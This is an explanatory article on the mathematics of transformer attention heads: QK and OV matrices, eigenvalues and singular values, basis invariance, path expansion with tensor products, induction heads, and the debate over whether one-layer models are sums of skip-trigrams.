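# Eigenvalues, matrix decompositions and tensor products in the analysis of transformer attention

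## What an attention head computes, and the matrices it contains

A transformer is the type of neural network behind large language models such as GPT-3. It takes in text and predicts what comes next, mostly by multiplying matrices. Its attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. GPT-2, a small model by current standards, has 144 attention heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what the network computes.

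Much of the work on attention heads builds on a rewriting of the attention equations in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework* describes each head by two matrices, one that determines where the head attends and one that determines what it copies from there. Researchers can then apply the standard tools of linear algebra. Tensor products give a notation for how heads combine across layers, and eigenvalues and singular values summarize a matrix of half a million entries in a short list of numbers. This material takes effort to learn, and a co-author of the 2021 paper has since advised readers to skip parts of it. Researchers therefore need to know which of these tools reveal something about a model that simpler methods would not. Some simpler methods are strong alternatives, such as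 looking at which words a head attends to, or removing the head and seeing what the model gets wrong.

### From tokens to predictions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models of the 2021 paper). The embedding matrix $W_E$ gives each token a vector of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers, typically 768 in those models. The model keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token position, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes an output from the residual stream and adds it to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far.

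After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A layer has two parts. The attention heads come first and move information between positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector (typically four times as long), applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The nonlinear function prevents the two matrices from being merged into one. This is part of why Elhage and colleagues mostly studied attention-only models, which are transformers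 without MLPs, though they call the omission a major weakness. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

They also set aside two smaller complications, biases and layer normalisation. Biases are constants that a layer adds to its results, and one can fold them into the weights by giving the stream an extra dimension that always equals one. Layer normalisation is harder to fold in. Each time a layer reads the stream, it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Every step except the division is a fixed operation that one can merge into the next matrix. The division multiplies the whole vector by a single number that varies from token to token, which changes how strongly the layer reads the stream but not the vector's direction. As a result, it is hard to compare the sizes of contributions that pass through different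 layers.

### One head, step by step

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ before the head writes there, and let $x_j$ be the stream at position $j \le i$. The head has four weight matrices. With a head size $d_{\text{head}}$ of 64, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each have 64 rows and 768 columns, and $W_O$ has 768 rows and 64 columns.

1. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the present position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position up to and including it. Each is a list of 64 numbers.
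2. It takes the dot product of the query with every key and divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, which keeps the scores in a moderate range.
3. A softmax over these scores gives the weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one. The table of all such weights is the attention pattern $A$.
4. The head averages the values with these weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
5. It multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

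Substituting the definitions into one another gives

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}\, x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

The four matrices enter only in pairs. The QK matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines the scores and so the attention pattern. The OV matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what the head writes once the pattern is given. (Some of the literature writes vectors as rows, which reverses the order: in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the OV matrix is $W_V W_O$.)

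Software usually runs a layer's heads together. It stacks their averaged values into one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head shows that the result is the sum of the separate head outputs, so we can study each head alone.

The best-known kind of head is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head at the second "Harry" attends to "Potter" and raises its logit.

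### Large matrices of low rank

$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are both 768 × 768 matrices with 589,824 entries each, but their rank is at most 64. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the space that its outputs fill, and the rank of a product cannot exceed the smallest dimension of its factors. For $W_{OV}$, that dimension is 64, the length of the value vector, so at least 704 independent directions of the residual stream have no effect on what the head copies. The same limit holds for $W_{QK}$ because queries and keys also have 64 entries. In practice, models keep the factors separate because multiplying by the full products would take much more computation.

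The factors contain slightly more than the head's function does. Take any invertible matrix $M$ with 64 rows and columns, and replace $W_Q$ by $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $M^{-\top} W_K$ (the inverse, transposed). Every query and key changes, yet

$$(M W_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K ,$$

and all the scores stay as they were. An invertible matrix between $W_V$ and $W_O$ cancels in the same way. So it makes little sense to ask what the third number of a query stands for.

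Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved the converse in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*. Suppose the products have the highest rank that the head size allows, and no two heads in a set share a QK matrix. Then two sets of attention weights that give identical outputs on every input of every length differ only by such cancelling matrices and by the order of the heads. The function therefore determines $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, but not their factors, which is a good reason to analyse the products.

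The formulas above don't account for word order, which transformers add in several ways. In rotary position embedding (RoPE), the model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, writes the resulting score with a separate matrix for every distance between two tokens. A RoPE head therefore has a family of QK matrices, and $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the one for distance zero. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that RoPE also narrows the choice of $M$. ALiBi, which subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to distance, does not change the QK matrix.

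### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $M$ only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. The number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Eigenvalues can be negative or complex. For example, a quarter-turn of the plane keeps no nonzero real vector on its original line, and its eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) drops the demand that input and output lie along the same line. It writes any matrix as a sum

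$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

in which each term detects one input direction $v$, and writes one output direction $u$ with strength $\sigma$. The $u$ and $v$ are the singular vectors, all of length one, and the $\sigma$ are the singular values, which are never negative. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. A head of size 64 has at most 64 nonzero singular values in each of its two matrices, and at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues.

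Two toy OV matrices on a two-dimensional stream show how the summaries differ:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A_1$ doubles the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second. Its eigenvalues are 2 and −1, but its singular values are 2 and 1, which don't show the sign flip. $A_2$ doubles the second coordinate and writes the result into the first. Both its eigenvalues are zero, but its singular values are 2 and 0. Eigenvalues are useful for studying copying, where a head's output should resemble its input, but they can all be zero for a head that moves information from one part of the residual stream to another.

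### A map and a form

$W_{OV}$ maps residual-stream vectors to residual-stream vectors, so we can ask whether an output points in the same direction as its input. $W_{QK}$ defines a bilinear form, which takes two vectors and returns a score, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, that is linear in each vector separately. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) describes it as an alternative metric on the embedding space, one that compares two tokens without explicit queries or keys. It is not a metric in the strict sense, because the score can be negative and can change when the two tokens are swapped.

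$W_{QK}$ is square, so it still has eigenvalues, but they mean less. Suppose the residual stream had a single dimension, so that $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ were each a single number, equal to its own eigenvalue. If we doubled every value in the stream and halved every weight that reads from it, the model would behave as before. $W_{OV}$ would not change, because it reads from the stream once and writes to it once, so the halving and doubling cancel. $W_{QK}$ would fall to a quarter of its value, because it reads from the stream twice and never writes to it.

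Any bilinear form splits into a symmetric part, which stays the same when the two vectors are swapped, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. Only the symmetric part affects a vector's score with itself. In one GPT-2 head, Migliarini found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of the symmetric part were negative, and proposed that these caused the head's "self-suppressing" behaviour. O'Desky later checked all 9,512 heads of fourteen language models and found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative in every head, so their presence alone does not explain why one head behaves differently from another.

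Training has nothing to do with it. When a vector $x$ meets itself, with query $q = W_Q x$ and key $k = W_K x$, the unscaled score is

$$q \cdot k = \tfrac14 |q + k|^2 - \tfrac14 |q - k|^2 ,$$

which is 64 squares with a plus sign and 64 with a minus sign. As long as $q$ and $k$ can vary independently, which almost any weights allow when the head size is at most half the width of the stream, the symmetric part has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. A head with random weights has them too. The presence of negative eigenvalues therefore cannot explain why one head suppresses and another does not. Their sizes might, since these do vary from head to head.

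### A stream without preferred axes

The architecture gives no reason to expect any single one of the residual stream's 768 coordinates to encode something meaningful. For any rotation $R$ of the 768-dimensional space, we can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$ on the right. $R^\top$ cancels $R$, so the logits stay the same, but every coordinate now holds a mixture of the old ones. $W_{OV}$ becomes $R\,W_{OV} R^\top$, and $W_{QK}$ changes in the same way.

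Researchers say that the residual stream and the spaces of queries, keys and values have no privileged basis. The MLP neurons do have one, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and rotating the activations before applying it generally gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. Studying single neurons can therefore make sense. In the other spaces, quantities that do not depend on the choice of axes are more attractive.

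| Quantity | Under a rotation | Under any invertible change of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries of $W_{OV}$ or $W_{QK}$ | can change | can change |
| Rank of either matrix | fixed | fixed |
| Eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ | fixed | fixed |
| Singular values of either matrix | fixed | can change |
| Eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ | fixed | can change |
| Count of positive and negative eigenvalues in the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$ | fixed | fixed |

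Which column applies depends on the model's normalisation. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotations preserve that size and general stretches do not. Once RMSNorm's learned scales are absorbed into the neighbouring weights, only rotations leave the model's function intact, so singular values are safe to use. Ordinary layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction, the vector of all ones. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an earlier compression method, SliceGPT, removes this exception by absorbing the subtraction into adjacent matrices. *QuaRot* (2024) relies on the invariance under rotation to rotate language models so that they run in four-bit arithmetic.

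Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a trained 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream. They found that 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Swapping layer normalisation for a version without preferred axes did not remove the effect. Rotating that modified model after training barely changed its loss, so the function it computed did not depend on the axes. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These performed as well as the original, and the extreme values vanished from the stream. Adam, the usual training algorithm, remained the most likely cause, because it rescales each weight's update separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. A follow-up post, *adam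 optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model and reports that they do not appear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaces Adam.

The same thing happens inside heads. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The models in each pair initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys within each head. Under stochastic gradient descent they stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the relative difference between their QK matrices was 56%. The products still determine what each trained head computes, but the products that training reaches depend partly on the choice of axes within the head, which does not affect its function.

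## Writing a transformer as a sum of paths: the evidence from algebra

A model's predictions depend on many heads at once, and heads in later layers read what earlier heads wrote. To see how their matrices combine, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the layers of an attention-only model, a procedure they call path expansion. The result is a sum of routes from the input tokens to the output logits. Once we know the attention patterns, this sum equals the model's output exactly, up to the simplifications discussed below. The expansion therefore needs no experiment, but finding out which routes matter does require one.

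### One head as a tensor product

Write the residual stream as a table $x$ with one row for each position and one column for each of the 768 coordinates. A head acts on both sides of this table. Its attention pattern mixes the rows, and its weight matrices transform each row separately. The tensor product $P \otimes Q$ means "apply $P$ across positions and $Q$ to the vector at each position". Once the head has its attention pattern, it does three things:

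$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})\,(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\; x .$$

The factors are the head's value, averaging and output steps, in order from right to left. Id is the identity matrix, so it marks the side of the table that a step leaves unchanged.

Mixing positions and transforming vectors don't interfere with each other, so their order doesn't matter. This gives the mixed-product rule, $(P \otimes Q)(R \otimes S) = (PR) \otimes (QS)$. We apply it twice:

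$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id}\cdot A \cdot \mathrm{Id}) \otimes (W_O \cdot \mathrm{Id} \cdot W_V)\; x = (A \otimes W_{OV})\; x .$$

We can check this by hand on two tokens, with a two-dimensional stream and a head of size one. Let

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix},$$

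and let the two token vectors be $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. The first token can attend only to itself. The values are 4 and 8. The averages are 4 for the first token and $0.25 \cdot 4 + 0.75 \cdot 8 = 7$ for the second. Multiplying by $W_O$ gives outputs of $(12, 4)$ and $(21, 7)$.

In coordinates, the tensor product is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry $A_{ij}$ with the block $A_{ij} W_{OV}$. If we stack the two token vectors into one column, a single multiplication gives the same outputs:

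$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 1.5 & 2.25 & 4.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.75 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 \\ 4 \\ 21 \\ 7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

We can also write the head's computation in ordinary matrix notation. If the token vectors are the rows of a matrix $X$, the head computes $A X W_{OV}^\top$, whose rows are again $(12, 4)$ and $(21, 7)$. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) used this form in *Attention is not all you need* to expand attention networks into paths nine months before the Anthropic paper, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the structure is the same. The tensor form adds no content for a single head, but it is convenient because $A \otimes W_{OV}$ describes the operation without its input, so we can add and multiply such operations like terms in a polynomial. The full Kronecker matrix is impractical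 to compute with, since it would have about 1.6 million rows and as many columns for the 2,048-token contexts of the models in the Anthropic paper.

### From zero layers to two

A model without any layers embeds each token and immediately unembeds it:

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E .$$

A transformer with no layers can't move information between positions, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which. Its only term, the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, remains in deeper models as the direct path. Elhage and colleagues found that this path often holds pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

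With one attention layer, the stream contains the embedding plus the output of every head. The model is a product of three factors, and multiplying them out gives

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E) = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E).$$

Each head now has its own term. The matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ is the head's OV circuit. It has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the effect on one output token's logit when the head attends fully to one source token. The QK circuit $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$ is a matrix of the same size, and each entry is the score with which one token attends to another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries.

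Large entries in the two tables together correspond to skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token make some next token more likely. Elhage and colleagues found, for example, "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Another pattern arises because the name "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads at "R" attend back to the whole name and raise the logit of "alph".

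A second layer adds a new kind of term:

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E) + \sum_{h_1, h_2} (A^{h_2} A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E).$$

The middle sum runs over the heads of both layers. In the last sum, $h_1$ is a first-layer head and $h_2$ is a second-layer head that moves information $h_1$ has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it has an attention pattern and an OV matrix like a real head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the product of their patterns attends two tokens back. They suggest this may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back.

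At each layer, a path either skips the layer or goes through one of its $H$ heads, so $L$ layers give $(1 + H)^L$ paths. One layer of 12 heads gives 13 paths. Two such layers give 169, made up of one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 virtual heads. Dong and colleagues group the paths by length, with $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths passing through exactly $l$ heads. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, which would give about 23 trillion paths even without its MLPs.

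So path expansion is practical only if a few short paths account for most of the output. Dong and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They studied networks without MLPs or skip connections (the additions that let the stream bypass a layer). Under a bound on the size of the weights, they proved that the output converges extremely fast with depth to a table whose rows are all the same, which erases the differences between positions. They infer that long paths contribute little and that networks with skip connections behave like collections of shallow ones. This inference is loose, because the collapse is so fast only when each layer computes its attention from a table that is already nearly uniform, and skip connections in a real model keep the tokens distinct. A long path through heads that each attend sharply to one token does not average tokens together.

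Elhage and colleagues measured the contribution of virtual heads in a two-layer model. Deleting a virtual head is awkward, because no part of the running model corresponds to it, so they ran the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Record what each head would write, but add nothing to the stream. The loss is now that of the direct path alone.
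3. Run it once more with the same patterns, and let each head write the output saved in step 2. Those outputs came from the embeddings alone, so the loss now includes the single-head terms and excludes the virtual heads.

The difference between the step 3 loss and the normal loss measures the virtual heads' contribution. It was small, and most of the benefit from single heads came from the second layer. But this was one small model, and virtual heads can matter a lot in others. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with two layers of one head each to pick the correct name from two. Removing the first head's output from what the second head copies, while leaving it in the queries and keys, cut accuracy by about 93%.

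### How a second-layer head chooses where to attend

The expansion of the logits treats the attention patterns as fixed. In a one-layer model this omits little, because the patterns come directly from the QK circuit. A second-layer head computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that first-layer heads have written to, so its pattern can be much more complex.

Let $x$ now stand for the embeddings. After the first layer, the stream is $(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h)\,x$. If we substitute this on both sides of the second-layer head's $W_{QK}$ and multiply out, the score becomes a sum of terms that Elhage and colleagues write as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. Leaving aside the division by 8, such a term adds

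$$\sum_{a,b} (A_q)_{ia}\,(A_k)_{jb}\; x_a^\top W x_b$$

to the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Here $A_q$ records where the information in the query came from, $A_k$ records where the information in the key came from, and $W$ compares the two. Each of $A_q$ and $A_k$ is either the identity, for information that was at the position from the start, or the pattern of a first-layer head. When $A_q$ is a head's pattern, the earlier head has shaped the query, which is Q-composition. When $A_k$ is a head's pattern, it has shaped the key, which is K-composition. (The virtual heads above arise from V-composition, where an earlier head shapes the value.)

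With 12 heads in the first layer, there are 13 choices on each side, so the score of every second-layer head has 169 terms. One term involves no composition, 12 involve composition only on the query side, 12 only on the key side, and 144 on both.

The tensor form is most useful in this case. Given the input $X$, we can still write a single term in ordinary notation, as $A_q X W X^\top A_k^\top$. But the operation itself takes two tables, one for queries and one for keys, and returns a third table of scores, so it needs six indices, more than the two a matrix has. The three factors of $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$ represent the two movements of information and the comparison separately, which makes it possible to guess what a term is for.

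The induction head comes from one of these terms. Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous token, and call its pattern $A_{\text{prev}}$. A second-layer head that uses its output only in the keys has the term $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A_{\text{prev}} \otimes W$, with

$$W = W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} .$$

Since $A_{\text{prev}}$ shifts everything by one position, the double sum reduces to $x_i^\top W x_{j-1}$. If $W$ gives a high value when its two inputs are the same token and a low value otherwise, position $i$ attends to any position $j$ whose preceding token matches the token at $i$.

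Take the text "Harry Potter smiled. Harry", drop the full stop, and put a start marker in front, as the models in the 2021 paper have. Let $W$ give 5 for a match and 0 for anything else. The second "Harry" then scores the positions as follows:

| Position | Token there | Token that its key carries | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | Harry | start marker | 0 | 0.7% |
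| 3 | Potter | Harry | 5 | 97.4% |
| 4 | smiled | Potter | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | Harry | smiled | 0 | 0.7% |

Almost all the attention goes to "Potter". If the head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, "Potter" becomes the likely next token. A one-layer model can't do this in general, because its key at "Potter" depends only on that token and its position, not on the token before it.

The derivation implies that, for any head that works this way, the product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ should match identical tokens and the head's OV circuit should copy. Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions with eigenvalues. They also gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together is useless on such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token.

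Real induction heads can use additional terms. A term $A_{\text{prev}} \otimes A_{\text{two back}} \otimes W$ compares the token before the present one with the token two before the source. When it adds to the term above, the head attends more to sources where the two preceding tokens match the present token and the one before it. After "Mr Harry", for example, it attends more to a token that followed an earlier "Mr Harry" than to one that followed "Harry" without "Mr".

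### The same sums as drawings

Formulas with several index letters are hard to read, and physicists have long used drawings instead. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) applies a notation that Roger Penrose introduced in 1971 to the transformer equations. In this notation, an array of numbers is a shape with one line, or "leg", for each index, so a vector has one leg and a matrix has two. Joining two legs means multiplying the entries and summing over the shared index, so a matrix product is two matrices joined by a line. A bare line is the identity matrix, and two unconnected shapes side by side are a tensor product.

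The number of loose legs shows whether the result is a number, a vector or a matrix. Taylor gives the example of a sum over thirteen indices of ten arrays. In symbols, the reader has to match up all the letters to work out which it is. In the drawing, no leg is loose, so the result is a number. The reader can also see identities such as $\mathrm{Tr}(AB) = \mathrm{Tr}(BA)$ by sliding one shape around a loop. For a transformer with its attention patterns frozen, the drawing has one leg for position and one for the stream's coordinates. Only the attention patterns attach to the position leg, so the reader can see that nothing else moves information between tokens.

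The drawings also show all three kinds of composition together. Taylor treats each layer's heads together and expands a two-layer model into ten terms. Two terms, the direct path and the first layer's output, do not involve the second layer. The other eight come from the second layer, whose query, key and value can each use either the original embeddings or the first layer's output, giving $2 \times 2 \times 2$ combinations.

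As Taylor points out, this expansion is "not technically true as written", because it also splits the queries and keys. The softmax acts on the whole score, and the softmax of a sum is not the sum of the softmaxes. The path expansion of the logits avoids this problem by leaving the attention patterns whole. If we treat each layer's heads together there too, it has only four terms.

Taylor then builds an induction head by hand, with an identity matrix for the matching and a shift by one position for the previous-token head. A short program runs it on six random vectors repeated three times, and the attention pattern has the expected diagonal stripes, which confirms that the single term is enough to produce induction. In a trained model, the other terms must also be small enough not to outweigh it, and the drawing doesn't show whether they are.

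### Where the expansion stops being exact

MLPs are the largest omission. The expansion can go up to an MLP's neurons and start again after them, but it cannot pass through. In a one-layer model with an MLP, Elhage and colleagues write the input to the neurons as

$$\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_I W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_I W_{OV}^h W_E),$$

where $W_I$ is the MLP's first matrix. This is the one-layer formula with $W_I$ in place of $W_U$, and it tells us how much each token excites each neuron, either directly or through a given head. On the far side, the MLP's second matrix followed by $W_U$ gives the effect of each neuron on the logits. In between, each neuron applies its nonlinear function to the total of all the paths that reach it, and that total no longer splits up.

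Layer normalisation causes less trouble. Its one awkward step divides the vector at each position by a number $s_j$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $1/s_j$. A head that reads the normalised stream computes

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, \frac{x_j}{s_j}, \qquad\text{which is}\qquad (A D \otimes W_{OV})\,x .$$

The division acts on the position side, like the attention pattern. If we freeze these scales along with the patterns, the path expansion is exact again, with an extra factor for each normalisation that a path passes through. Dong and colleagues instead put the division into the weight matrices, which then depend on the input. Either way, the weights alone no longer determine a path's strength, and removing one head changes the size of the residual stream, which rescales every path that feeds into a later layer.

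Position encoding mostly affects the scores. The models in the 2021 paper add a position vector $p_i$ to the stream just before computing queries and keys, so the score is

$$(x_i + p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + p_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j .$$

The last term depends only on the two positions. A previous-token head can rely on it, and the QK circuit over tokens remains a separate table.

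RoPE, which most recent language models use, does not split up like this. It rotates the 64 coordinates of a query or key in 32 pairs, each at its own speed. As *LeRoPE* (2026) sets out, the angle per token is usually $10{,}000^{-2m/64}$ for pair $m$, with $m$ running from 0 to 31. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 47,000. In the dot product, only the rotation $R_{j-i}$ for the distance between the two tokens remains, so the head's family of QK matrices is

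$$W_{QK}^{(j-i)} = W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K .$$

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) notes that one cannot choose these matrices independently, because they all come from the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The score also has no separate position term. How it changes with distance depends on the sizes and angles of the particular query and key, and according to *LLM Biases* (2026) this makes it hard to isolate a clean positional factor.

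For path expansion, the damage is limited to one side. RoPE leaves the values alone, as *RoVE* (2026) points out, so the OV matrices stay the same at every distance and the expansion of the logits survives unchanged. In the expansion of the scores, the $W$ in $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$ now varies with $j - i$ and no longer stands apart from the positions. An induction head has to match tokens at many distances, so checking $W$ at distance zero is not enough to confirm that it does so. (*RoVE* itself proposes rotating the values as well, which would give a head a different OV matrix for each distance too.)

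The softmax remains in every model discussed here. Although a score is a sum of terms, the softmax keeps their effects on attention from adding up. Suppose a head chooses between two positions. If both have a score of 0, a term that adds 2 to one of them raises its attention from 50% to 88%. If that position already has a score of 5 and the other still has 0, the same term raises its attention from 99.3% to 99.9%. A term's effect on attention therefore depends on all the other terms and on every other token the head could attend to.

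### Is a one-layer model a set of skip-trigrams?

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of a bigram model (the direct path) and several skip-trigram models, one for each head. One can read the tables of these models from the weights. This description leads to a prediction about errors, because a head's effect on a skip-trigram is the product of two numbers, neither of which depends on all three tokens. The first is how much the present token attends to the source token, and the second is how much the source token raises the output token's logit.

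Consider the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose that "in" gives 0.4 of its attention to "keep" and "at" gives 0.2, and that full attention to "keep" would raise the logit of "mind" by 5 and of "bay" by 3. The head then adds:

| Present token | to "mind" | to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| at | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The head cannot promote the two correct phrases without also promoting "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In this example it adds more to "at mind" than to "at bay". Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the product of the two correct entries always equals the product of the two wrong ones. Elhage and colleagues report that they frequently saw errors of this kind in the heads of their one-layer models. The algebra explains a flaw that would look baffling from the model's outputs alone. However, it applies only to a single head, and another head or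 the direct path from "at" to "bay" can make up for the error. They did not measure how much the error worsens the model's predictions.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected to the description itself. If a head attends more to one token, it must attend less to the others, so the effects of earlier tokens don't simply add up. His example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the last letter from the first three.

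No set of skip-trigrams can solve this. Let each earlier letter add some amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and call these amounts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with a constant $k$ for the bigram from Q. The four strings require

$$a + c + k > 0, \quad b + d + k > 0, \quad a + d + k < 0, \quad b + c + k < 0 .$$

The two sums on the left add up to $a + b + c + d + 2k$, and so do the two on the right. This total must be positive for the left pair and negative for the right pair.

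A one-layer model with two heads solves it. From Q, one head gives B a very high score, A and Q very low scores, and C and D a score of zero. If the string starts with B, the head attends to B and writes nothing. If it starts with A, the head attends to C or D, and writes T for C and F for D. The other head swaps the roles of A and B and writes the opposite letters. B contributes nothing to the logits and acts only by drawing attention away from C and D, an effect that a table of separate skip-trigrams cannot express.

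One of the framework's authors replied that this was competition between skip-trigrams. On this reading, an entry in the QK circuit is like the binding strength between two proteins, which is a real property of the pair even though a stronger rival can block the binding. The author agreed that the example was new and clarifying, and explained that "independent" in the paper referred to separate heads, not skip-trigrams within a head.

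The two sides disagree less than it seems. Shlegeris's example does not refute path expansion, because path expansion takes the attention patterns as given and the example works by changing them. The claim that a one-layer model is a sum of independent skip-trigrams is false, and the reply does not defend it. A weaker claim still holds and is useful: the direct path, the QK and OV circuits, the position terms and the softmax together determine everything a one-layer model does, but each attention score has to be interpreted relative to the others.

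Adhikari trained models on six-token sequences in which one of two names appears twice and the model must produce the other. A one-layer model with a single head gave each name about 50%, and a model with two heads was always right. Adhikari argues that skip-trigrams cannot solve this task and that the result therefore supports Shlegeris. However, the task is impossible only for skip-trigrams that ignore position. If a name in either of the first two places adds 1 to its own logit, and a name in the third place subtracts 1 from its own, the correct name ends up with 1 and every other name with 0. Shlegeris's argument allows skip-trigrams to depend on position, so solving this task does not show that a model goes beyond them. The two-head model may still do so, since one of its heads attended to different places depending on the order of the names.

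Thinking in skip-trigrams can also mislead in practice. In an Anthropic toy model, the researchers believed they had found several heads sharing a task that no small set of heads could do cleanly. According to a comment on *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, they had probably missed a simpler algorithm because they kept treating a one-layer model as a set of skip-trigrams.

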